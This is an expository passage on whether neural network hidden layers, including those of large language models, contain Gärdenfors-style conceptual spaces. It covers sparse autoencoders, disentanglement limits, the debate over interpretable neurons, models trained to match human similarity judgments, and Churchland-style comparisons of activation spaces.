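Some parts of a network have no preferred axes. Most language models are transformers, in which blocks called MLPs contain the hidden units, or neurons, and add their outputs to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts separately on each number in the stream itself, so the surrounding weights can be adjusted to undo a rotation of it.

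### Units, directions and curves

Someone looking for a quality dimension in a layer can therefore start with single units, but Smolensky's conceptual coordinates are a reason to look at directions too. A direction v gives each input the value v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …, a weighted sum of the units' activations. In the XOR network, the output unit uses the direction (1, −2), which gives each input the value h₁ − 2h₂.

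The usual tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critical discussion of these tools, explains the idea. The autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

with only a few of the weights f above zero for any one input. The dictionary can contain more directions than the layer has units, so the directions may overlap. Sparsity is an additional assumption, and it does what the unequal widths did for the RBF units, because a rotated dictionary would usually need more active weights.

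A quality may also need more than one direction. Hues form a circle, which does not fit on a line, and Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character count along a curve in activation space. A 2024 discussion in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread allows for multidimensional features. It argues that most methods would need little change to handle them, and that whether features behave linearly matters much more.

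In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested such linear behaviour with steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change what it writes. Hewitt found a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one of them writing with negative sentiment, depending on how far one moves along it. Two other vectors each steer towards their own task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task. A quality dimension should not behave like this, because moving further along the weight dimension makes a thing heavier without changing its colour.

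However, Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, and accepts that other directions may behave linearly. Hewitt also doubts that anyone can separate natural directions from artificial ones, and asks those who rely on the distinction to define it. For a conceptual space, one could restrict the test to points that real inputs produce, which would exclude points like (1, 0.5) in the XOR network. It would then be unclear whether steering along a direction stays within those points.

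Any method of finding directions also needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. (The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon, in which standard statistics found apparent responses to pictures of people.) A direction that seems to represent hue is therefore weak evidence of learned structure unless it matches hue more clearly than the best direction in an untrained copy of the network.

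### Integral and separable dimensions in a small network

If people treat two dimensions as separable, a network might also represent them separately. Tijsseling and Gluck (2002), in *A connectionist approach to processing dimensional interaction*, tested this with a design by Shepard. Shepard had used eight circles that varied in size and in the tilt of a line drawn from the centre to the edge. Plotted by size and tilt, the circles form a regular octagon whose neighbours differ alternately in one dimension and in both. The sides all have the same Euclidean length, but in Manhattan distance the diagonal sides are longer by a factor of √2. People less often confused neighbours that differed in both dimensions, which suggests that size and tilt are separable.

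Tijsseling and Gluck passed images of these circles through Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a certain orientation, much like cells in the first visual area of the brain. The filter responses went to a network with three hidden units and eight outputs, one for each stimulus. They ran the same test on three further sets of stimuli:

- rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a vertical line inside them (separable)
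- rectangles that varied in height and width (integral)
- pairs of parallel lines that varied in their two lengths (integral)

Tijsseling and Gluck trained five networks on each set, and assumed that the further apart two stimuli are in the hidden layer, the less often people would confuse them. For the separable sets, neighbours that differed in one dimension were closer together than those that differed in both. The distances for Shepard's circles correlated at −0.85 with the human confusions. The integral sets did not show this pattern. Changing one physical dimension moved the stimulus along both main directions in the hidden layer. They warn that the result for the rectangles with a line may be unreliable, because rescaling the height shifts the distances unevenly.

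They also trained the network on size and tilt as two numbers, without images or filters. The hidden layer then looked as it did for integral dimensions, although people treat size and tilt as separable. Their explanation is that nothing in backpropagation, the standard training method, prevents a network from rotating the space. Rotation is possible, but the result does not prove it, because rotating a space leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. The way they scaled the numbers may also have contributed. They coded 80 degrees as 0.8 and 3.251 centimetres as 0.03251, so tilt varied at least ten times as much as size, which could have stretched the hidden space in one direction.

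The filter responses showed most of the difference between separable and integral sets before any training. So the network's dimensions came largely from the filters, which Tijsseling and Gluck had modelled on human vision.

Whether two dimensions pass a test for integrality can also depend on what the network has to learn. Tijsseling and Gluck counted how many passes through the stimuli a network needed to learn to sort them by one dimension, as a substitute for reaction times. The stimuli were lines that varied in location and orientation, which people treat as integral dimensions. Variation in the irrelevant dimension slowed learning, but only if the network also had to name each stimulus.

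People learn a category more easily if it depends on one dimension than on two. In Tijsseling and Gluck's last experiment, a network trained with ordinary backpropagation showed no such difference, because it can place a boundary in any direction. They then gave each input and hidden unit an adjustable attention strength that multiplies its signal. With this addition, the network learned the one-dimensional categories more easily and learned all the categories about twice as fast. Multiplying each unit separately treats the units' own axes differently from rotated ones, just as applying a nonlinearity to each unit does.

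### What data alone cannot settle

Tijsseling and Gluck supplied much of the structure through the filters. Many researchers hoped a network could find the right dimensions in unlabelled data, an aim known as disentanglement. In a disentangled representation, changing one factor that produced the data, such as an object's size, changes only one of the network's dimensions.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no unsupervised method can guarantee a disentangled representation without further assumptions. If the data x depend on two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere. Either z or f(z) could have produced exactly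 the same data, so x alone doesn't determine which is correct, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other.

In the simplest example, two independent factors have standard normal distributions. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which are also independent and standard normal. Independent factors with other distributions can be converted to normal distributions, rotated, and converted back. For example, if size and hue are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, an object with size 0.84 and hue 0.50 becomes (1, 0) on the normal scale, (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation, and (0.76, 0.76) after the conversion back. The two new factors are also independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, but each mixes size with hue.

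Under the theorem, a network may still find the right factors, but the data do not guarantee it. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors. They compared six methods at six settings each, and trained every combination from 50 random starting points. The random start and the settings affected the outcome more than the method did. They also found no reliable way for someone interpreting the models to pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels for the true factors.

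*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) names three things that can make up for the missing information: explicit supervision, implicit supervision, and built-in assumptions that suit the data. With explicit supervision, researchers label the factors or train the network to use dimensions they have chosen. Implicit supervision could consist of pairs of images known to differ in a single factor. In the example, reducing the size from 0.84 to 0.50 changes both mixed factors from 0.76 to 0.50, so such a pair rules out the mixed factors.

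An older result shows that recovering independent factors requires strong built-in assumptions. If the factors combine linearly and are not normally distributed, linear independent component analysis can recover them, apart from their order and scale. If they combine nonlinearly, as size and hue do in the pixels of an image, recovery is generally not guaranteed.

This weakens a proposal that Clark, Lerchner and colleagues (2021) make in *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions*, drawing on Gärdenfors. They define concepts as sets of values on separable dimensions and assume that representation learning can supply those dimensions. Their mathematics does not depend on where the dimensions come from, but obtaining the dimensions requires one of the additional sources of information.

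The theorem covers learning without labels, so it does not apply directly to a network that learns to classify images. Labels such as "apple" provide information, but they do not specify which qualities make up an apple.

### The dispute over single neurons

There is no general guarantee that a trained layer has identifiable dimensions, so researchers have to examine what training has produced. In 2026, they disagreed sharply about whether individual neurons in large models are meaningful.

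The case against treating neurons as a layer's dimensions rests on polysemanticity, which means that a neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. On this view, a layer's preferred axes generally don't match single concepts, and sparse autoencoders should be better at finding directions that do.

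Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects this explanation. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish the older view. The paper counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Much of the remaining mixture arises when a neuron's job grows. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

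Inception v1 itself had architectural faults, according to Cammarata. With ordinary improvements, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata now contends that the famous cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026).

Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job, and gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. This neuron could be counted as having one job or three.

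Other studies avoid part of this problem by measuring what neurons do. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.

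In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one about a Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. A neuron could pass this test and still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

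But Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Facts are therefore distributed, although the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts. The ten features for character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also combinations of units.

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. The measurements that Tigges and colleagues published some weeks later partly address Potts's objection. Hilton's figure concerns how much remains to be explained, which could be a great deal even if neurons are the right unit.

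*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied a similar test to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the rise in loss at 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of these neurons had a clear meaning, a description with 286,000 entries would have far more dimensions than the small number Gärdenfors expects on the conceptual level.

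Each side may be partly right about a different part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects directions to overlap in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among MLP neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. This fits the mathematics, since MLP neurons have preferred axes and the residual stream does not.

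### One main job and one quality

Even if Cammarata is right that most poles have one main function, a neuron for the Titanic is a detector in Balkenius's sense rather than a quality dimension. With a quality dimension such as hue, every coloured thing has some value, and a value halfway along the scale carries as much information as one near the end. The Titanic neuron is inactive for most inputs and responds strongly to one subject and weakly to related ones. The input that activates it most is more like the prototype of a concept than an axis along which things vary.

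Measurements by Tigges and colleagues support the same conclusion. Neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If a neuron coded size by its activation level, the middle of the range should matter too, because most things are neither very large nor very small.

The two poles could still form a scale if they were opposites, such as light and dark. Counting the poles separately does not test whether they are opposites. If a neuron's positive pole detected ships and its negative pole detected legal terms, each pole would count as detecting one kind of thing, but no quality runs from ships to legal terms.

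Several neurons together might represent a dimension better than one neuron does. Cammarata found that a small version of the improved image model has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for specific kinds. This resembles Balkenius's coarse and fine detectors, except that the coarse and fine neurons belong to different models. The specific neurons could jointly code a quality such as car size if the cars they respond to most strongly formed an ordered series, as the features for character count do, and if later layers used that order. Testing this would require varying a car's size while keeping everything else constant, then disturbing the order of the responses to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

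## Training hidden layers to match perceptual and human similarity spaces

The people who build a network can supply information that its activities don't provide. They can choose the training images, label the qualities in them, or collect human similarity judgments and train a layer to reproduce those judgments. This is the design part of the claim about hidden layers. It is also relevant to grounding, because such training may tie positions in the layer to qualities that people perceive.

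### Latent variables as a domain

Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017), in *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations*, proposed learning a domain from unlabelled images. Their example was shape, which has no generally accepted set of dimensions. Colour does not need to be learned this way, because an engineer can program the conversion from pixels to hue, saturation and brightness.

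The proposal relies on InfoGAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator has to tell whether an image is real or generated. The discriminator must also recover the values of a few of the generator's inputs, called latent variables, from the image. Errors in recovering them add a penalty to the adversarial loss. Because the discriminator can't recover a variable that has no effect on the image, the penalty encourages the generator to give each latent variable a visible effect. After training, the discriminator can convert a new image into a list of latent values, which Bechberger and Kühnberger treat as the image's coordinates in the domain.

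They had three reasons to expect a conceptual space. First, when Chen and colleagues, who introduced InfoGAN, trained it on handwritten digits, the latent variables corresponded to digit type, rotation and stroke thickness. Second, researchers commonly assume that similar inputs get nearby latent points. Third, in a related network, moving in a straight line between two latent points gradually changed one image into the other.

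The paper reports no experiment, and these reasons fall short of what Gärdenfors's theory requires. The impossibility theorem for unsupervised factors implies that the loss does not guarantee separate variables for rotation and thickness. The distance between inputs can also differ from how similar people find them. Shifting a thin line drawing by a few pixels changes many pixel values, although people would hardly notice. A circle can also change smoothly into a square without the halfway image looking equally similar to both.

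The method needs no labels, but people still have to choose the number of latent variables, their distribution and the training images. To keep colour out of the shape domain, Bechberger and Kühnberger suggest using only black shapes on a white background, or penalising latent variables that correlate with known colour dimensions. Either way, someone must decide in advance what belongs to the domain. Bechberger and Kypridemou (2018), in *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks*, concede that dimensions extracted in this way "cannot claim any psychological validity".

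### Labelled concepts in the Conceptual VAE

Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, specified the domains themselves and used labels to train a network on them. Their images each showed a single shape and varied in colour, size, shape and vertical position. Each of the four domains had one latent dimension and three concepts, such as red, green and blue for colour. Two spare dimensions could absorb any other variation.

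The model is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder converts an image into a Gaussian distribution over the latent space, and its decoder tries to rebuild the image from a point drawn from that distribution. In an ordinary VAE, the loss also penalises the encoder's distribution for departing from a standard normal distribution. The Conceptual VAE replaces the standard normal with a separate Gaussian for each concept:

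loss = reconstruction error + sum over dimensions of KL(encoder's Gaussian, Gaussian of the label)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another name for relative entropy, which d'Aquin used to compare maps. For an image labelled "red", training moves the image's position on the colour dimension and the Gaussian for red towards each other. A concept is thus a learned mean and variance. In one trained model, the means were −0.77 for blue, −0.08 for green and 0.83 for red.

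To classify a new image, the model picks the concept with the smallest divergence in each domain. If the concepts lie well apart, the divergence depends mainly on

d² / (2σ²)

where d is the distance from the image to the concept's mean and σ² is the concept's variance. The variances were 0.013 for green and 0.028 for red. An image at 0.35 is nearer to green (0.43 away) than to red (0.48 away), but the formula gives about 6.9 for green and 4.1 for red, so the model classifies it as red. The colour categories are therefore not Voronoi cells around the means. They are not even all convex, because a point below about −4.8 would also count as red, although blue lies in between. Images are unlikely to land that far out, and the Gaussian for each single concept does meet the log-concavity condition.

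Shaikh and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 images, each labeled for every domain. They then tried fewer labels per image, using more images to compensate.

| Labels per image | Training images | Colour | Size | Shape | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

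The last four columns give the share of correct classifications on 300 test images. The model can evidently combine labels from different images, but these results do not show that it needs fewer labels, since the total was 12,000 each time.

High accuracy is not surprising here, because an ordinary classifier would also find the task easy. The order of the concepts is more interesting. In a version with seven colours, the model placed them along its colour dimension in the order blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow, green, which is the hue circle cut between green and blue. The labels contained no information about this order, so it must have come from the images, in which neighbouring hues look alike, and from the way the model learns. Shaikh and colleagues say they saw the same circular order consistently over several runs, with the cut in different places, but they give no count.

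The spacing of the shapes has less support. The model put the circle (0.09) between the triangle (−0.49) and the square (0.64), but nobody checked whether people judge the shapes this way. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, a later paper by the same team, says that the approach still has to prove useful on data from a psychology laboratory.

Shaikh and colleagues also doubt that this much supervision can scale to realistic images. Besides the labels, they supplied the list of domains and one dimension for each. Colour needs more than one dimension, but they reduced it to hue and let saturation and brightness vary at random. Each concept also combined independent values on the four dimensions, so the model could not represent links such as the one between a banana's colour and its sweetness. They leave concepts with such links to future work.

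### Building the space from human judgments

Bechberger and Kypridemou reversed the order of work. They first built a space from human similarity judgments and then trained a network to place images in it. To build the space, they used multidimensional scaling. If δ stands for the dissimilarities that people reported, a common version looks for the points x that minimise

stress = sum over all pairs of (δᵢⱼ − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)²

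Suppose three objects have dissimilarities of 3, 4 and 5. Points in a plane can match these exactly, but points on a line cannot, because the largest distance would have to equal the sum of the other two. The researcher has to choose a number of dimensions that fits the judgments well enough. Rotating the result does not change the stress, so the researcher also has to search the space for meaningful directions.

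Multidimensional scaling can also place only the objects that people have judged. A neural network can extend the space by learning to predict coordinates from pixels. Bechberger and Kypridemou tested this on 64 photographs of unfamiliar objects. Participants in an earlier study had arranged these photographs on a screen, 20 at a time, placing less similar objects further apart.

They passed the photographs through Inception-v3, a network that others had trained to sort images into 1,000 classes. They then trained a linear regression, with squared error as its loss, to predict the coordinates from the 2,048 activations in the network's second-to-last layer. To get more data, they made 1,000 altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping or blurring it. They held out all versions of one photograph at a time for testing. As a control, they randomly reassigned the photographs to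 the points and trained the regression again.

The paper reports the root mean squared error on the test images. The last two columns of this table show the regression errors multiplied by the square root of the number of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Always predicting the origin | Regression, shuffled points | Regression, correct points | Shuffled, rescaled | Correct, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
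| 2 | 0.441 | 0.333 | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.322 |
| 4 | 0.460 | 0.247 | 0.178 | 0.494 | 0.356 |
| 8 | 0.460 | 0.189 | 0.129 | 0.535 | 0.364 |

The regression on shuffled points has a much lower reported error than the baseline. This is odd because, if the points were assigned at random, the other photographs should contain no useful information about where the missing one belongs. Bechberger and Kypridemou suggest that shuffling may not have destroyed all the structure. More likely, they measured the baseline error as a distance in the whole space but the regression error per coordinate, which makes the regression error smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of dimensions.

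After rescaling, the shuffled regression is slightly worse than the baseline, as expected. The unshuffled regression still has a lower error than the baseline, at 0.356 against 0.460 in four dimensions. These errors imply that it explains about 40% of the variance, compared with 85% without rescaling. A later study by Bechberger and Kühnberger reported 39% for a similar test, which supports the rescaling.

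So the main finding holds, and the network's activations carry information about where people would place a new object. But the improvement is modest, and the rescaled errors do not support the paper's conclusion that the regression benefits from more dimensions. The regression also fitted its training images far better than the test images, because it had to fit thousands of weights from only 63 different photographs.

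### A similarity space for shape

The 64 objects differed in colour, shape and size, so their space covered more than one domain. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2021), in *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a space for shape alone, based on 62 people's ratings of the visual similarity of 60 black-and-white line drawings. In this space, drawings from visually coherent categories, such as birds, formed small convex regions that did not overlap. Three directions matched separate human ratings of how elongated the objects were, how curved their lines were and how they were oriented.

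Bechberger and Kühnberger trained networks on 82,500 sketches in 277 classes, plus the drawings. They compared two ways of learning the four coordinates. In transfer learning, they trained the network on another task first and then fitted a regression to its activations. In multi-task learning, they trained the network on both tasks together, with the loss

loss = loss on the other task + λ × squared error of the coordinates

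where λ sets how much the coordinates matter. Certain units in the hidden layer had to match the four coordinates. The other task was either to classify the sketches or to reconstruct them, as an autoencoder does. The table shows the best R² for each combination on drawings left out of training. An R² of 0 is no better than always predicting the origin.

| Other task | Transfer learning | Multi-task learning |
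| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Reconstruction | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Classification probably helps more because a classifier can discard details that don't affect what the object is, while an autoencoder must keep them. Altered versions of the same drawing formed clear clusters in the classifier's hidden layer but not in the autoencoder's.

The best result was about 0.61, in two dimensions. Bechberger and Kühnberger call this "clearly not good enough for practical applications". They blame the size of the network and the small number of rated drawings, and note that Sanders and Nosofsky reached about 0.77 with a larger network and 360 pictures of rocks.

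Bechberger and Kühnberger also compared human judgments with the geometry of an ordinary classifier that had not been trained to match them. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For the standard classifier, τ was 0.27. If there are no ties, the classifier and the participants agreed about 64% of the time on which of two pairs of drawings was more dissimilar, where chance is 50%. Different training settings raised τ to 0.33, but the coordinates became harder to predict, with R² falling from 0.52 to 0.45. A layer can therefore contain much of the information in a human similarity space even if its own distances match that space poorly.

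Besides collecting similarity ratings, the researchers in these experiments decided which changes to an image should leave its position in the space the same, and so made an assumption about which qualities matter. In the 2018 study, a mirrored photograph kept the coordinates of the original. In the shape study, Bechberger and Kühnberger did not mirror or rotate the 60 drawings, because orientation was one of the directions in the space.

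### Taste dimensions from a language model

Collecting human ratings is slow, so some researchers look for conceptual spaces in language models instead. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, represent a quality dimension by the description of a prototype. To estimate how sweet a banana is, they take the model's activations for "food item banana" and for "a very sweet food", and multiply the two vectors:

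sweetness(banana) = emb(food item banana) · emb(a very sweet food)

Here emb is the vector of activations that the model computes at the end of a short prompt containing the phrase. The product is large if the two vectors point in similar directions. The same description works for any food, so nobody has to label examples of sweet and unsweet foods.

This barely works without further training, because the descriptions and the names of the foods lie in different parts of the activation space. Kumar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, another language model, write a small dataset of 123 properties. For "long river", for example, it listed seven rivers such as the Nile, along with four properties that don't apply, such as "short river". They adjusted the model so that the average vector of the seven examples matched the correct property better than the wrong ones. The loss was

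−log( exp(f₀ · c / T) / sum over k of exp(fₖ · c / T) )

where c is the average vector of the examples, f₀ is the vector of the correct property, the sum runs over all five properties, and T is a constant. A further loss trained the model to rank things correctly on human ratings of rocks, smells and music.

The test used human ratings of 590 foods for sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness, umami and fattiness. The score is how often the method correctly picks which of two foods has more of a quality, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows the average score over the six qualities for Llama3-8B, a fairly small open model.

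| Training | Accuracy on taste |
| --- | --- |
| None | 53.5% |
| Ratings of rocks, smells and music | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o's dataset of properties | 72.4% |
| Both | 72.6% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the small dataset, which did not focus on perception. This suggests that the model already had much of the information about taste and that training mainly aligned the descriptions with the foods. But training also changed the layer, so the result does not show that the original layer had a sweetness dimension in this direction. In preliminary experiments, Kumar and colleagues instead tried to align the two sets of vectors with a linear map, but the results were not competitive.

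Accuracy also varied between qualities, from 60.6% for bitterness to 79.1% for saltiness. The sweetness scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ratings, although the model greatly overestimated coffee with sugar and underestimated cola. Kumar and colleagues expect the six scores together to predict how similar people find two foods, but have not tested this, so their results are evidence about the dimensions of the space and not about whether its distances track human similarity.

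### Comparing a language model with human similarity

Xu, Zhang and colleagues did test distances in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025). They showed LLaMA3-70B, a larger model from the same family, example pairs of descriptions and words, then gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it predict the word. They took the model's activations just before the answer as its representation of the concept. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat".

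Distances between these representations matched human judgments fairly well. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity, the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The distances also predicted 52.4% of people's choices when they picked the odd one out from pictures of three objects. Guessing would predict 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits any prediction to about 67.7%, so the model got a little over halfway from guessing to that limit. It did worst when people had apparently chosen by colour or texture.

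Xu and colleagues also looked for dimensions by using the representations to rate things on scales, such as animals by speed. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The same representations therefore support both distances and many graded qualities, which makes them closer to a conceptual space than if they supported only one of the two. The model was trained only to predict text, without human similarity judgments.

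### Churchland, Fodor and Lepore

Philosophers have long asked whether a network and a person share concepts if their similarity spaces agree. Paul Churchland's theory, state space semantics, holds that a network's state gets its content from its position in activation space relative to other states. On this view, two networks represent dogs similarly if their states for dogs occupy similar relative positions.

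Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that positions in different spaces cannot be compared. A network with ten hidden units has a ten-dimensional activation space, and no point in it has the same position as a point in a twelve-dimensional space. Even if two networks have the same number of hidden units, the third unit of one may respond to something quite different from the third unit of the other. Matching the axes would require already knowing that they stand for the same thing, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) addresses the idea that similarity of meaning could replace sameness of meaning if nobody can define sameness. The same objection applies, because similar positions also require a common space.

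Laakso and Cottrell, of the University of California, San Diego, replied that the comparison should use distances rather than positions. They list the distances between all pairs of stimuli in each network's hidden layer, then correlate the two lists. The lists are the same length even if the networks have different numbers of units.

For example, the textbook's network and Grosse's network each solve the XOR task with two hidden units. A third network can solve it with three, where one responds only to (1, 0), one only to (0, 1) and one only to (1, 1). Its output adds up the first two units' responses.

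| Pair of inputs | Textbook's network | Grosse's network | Three-unit network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

The distances in the textbook's network correlate at 0.93 with those in Grosse's network and at −0.35 with those in the three-unit network. So networks of different sizes can be compared, contrary to Fodor and Lepore's objection, though they may not be similar, as with the textbook's network and the three-unit one.

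Experiments are therefore needed to determine how similar trained networks are. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with different numbers of hidden units and different input encodings on the same categorisation task, and found that the hidden layers developed similar structures. Townsend (2023) extended their method to small face-recognition networks and found that the relations between categories of faces can vary from one network to another. Some of these relations may be artefacts that do not match any intuitive concept.

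Larger models also agree only in part. Xu and colleagues compared 67 language models and found that those good at naming concepts from descriptions had similar structures, while the weak ones differed from each other. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a more cautious result by Gröger and colleagues, who corrected such comparisons for model size. After this correction, the evidence for overall agreement was much weaker, but models still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours. If that is right, two models may share clusters of similar things without sharing the larger distances that a conceptual space also needs.

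The method also has the rescaling problem. When h₂ is made ten times as large without changing the outputs, as before, the distances in the textbook's network correlate at only 0.80 with the original ones. By this measure, the network is less similar to its rescaled version than to Grosse's network. Researchers have since proposed many other measures, but The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* argues that researchers still don't agree on what makes two neural systems alike.

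*Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* discusses another of Fodor and Lepore's objections in connection with Laakso and Cottrell's technique. People know different things about dogs because they have different histories. Dogs may lie closer to wolves for someone who has been bitten than for a dog breeder, though both mean the same by "dog". Distances reflect everything a system has learned about dogs, and correlating them does not separate the meaning of the word from this collateral information. The problem is smaller for Gärdenfors's theory if the comparison stays within one perceptual domain, such as colour, where personal history probably matters less.

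### Grounding and correlation

If Churchland is right that relative position determines content, a layer would share human content to the extent that its distances match those in human similarity spaces. Xu and colleagues lean towards the related view that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts rather than on contact with the world.

Grounding in Lieto and colleagues' sense requires more than matching relations, because relations alone do not determine which qualities are being compared. The dissimilarities 3, 4 and 5 could belong to three colours or to three musical tones. A richer set of distances would rule out more alternatives, but it would still describe only a pattern. A language model learns about colour and taste from what people have written about them. That may be enough to learn that lemons are sour, but the model's weak results on colour and texture suggest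 that text leaves out part of what people perceive.

A layer can also match human judgments for the wrong reason. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that comparing the similarity structures of two systems can lead to mistaken conclusions about how they work when the stimuli are complex. Suppose all the red objects in a test are round and all the yellow ones are long. A layer that responds only to colour could have the same distances between objects as one that responds only to shape, and both could match the judgments of people who attended to shape. Adding round yellow objects would distinguish the two layers. The line drawings in the shape study avoid this particular confusion because they have no colour.

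Networks that map images into a human similarity space have a stronger claim to grounding than a correlation over a fixed set of stimuli would give them, because they start from pixels and predict positions for drawings that were not in their training data. But they could still succeed on new drawings by relying on features that merely accompany the relevant quality. A direct test would be to stretch a drawing step by step and check whether its predicted point moves along the elongation direction while its values for curvature and orientation stay the same. Bechberger and Kühnberger intend to use these directions to describe new drawings, but only once the mapping is more accurate.

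The Conceptual VAE comes closer to passing such a test, though in the opposite direction. Shaikh and colleagues changed one latent coordinate at a time and decoded the result into an image. Moving along the colour dimension changed a shape's colour and left its size, form and position almost the same. This ties the dimension to a perceivable quality much more directly than matching distances does, even though its spacing was not derived from human similarity judgments.

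Grounding a position in a quality does not ensure that the rest of the network uses it. The 2018 study added the coordinates as an extra output to a finished network, so they did not affect how it classified images. In the multi-task shape networks, the units for the coordinates were in the layer that fed the classifier, so the classifier could use them, but the study did not test whether it did. Xu and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a language model may not use the representations they measured when it generates ordinary text.

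## Whether concepts form convex regions in deep networks

A researcher can test, using a set of inputs and their classes, whether the classes occupy convex regions of a hidden layer without knowing any of the layer's quality dimensions. This requires less information than checking the layer's distances, which takes human similarity judgments, or interpreting its axes, which takes some idea of the qualities they might represent.

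### Why the test does not need dimensions

Convexity survives every affine change of coordinates, f(x) = Ax + b, where A is an invertible matrix. For any points x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

f(tx + (1 − t)y) = t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y)

so a point a third of the way from x to y stays a third of the way. In the XOR network's hidden layer, the midpoint of (0, 0) and (2, 1) is (1, 0.5). In the alternative coordinates g₁ = h₁ − 2h₂ and g₂ = h₂, it becomes (0, 0.5), which is the midpoint of (0, 0) and (0, 1), so anyone testing for convexity would get the same answer in both descriptions.

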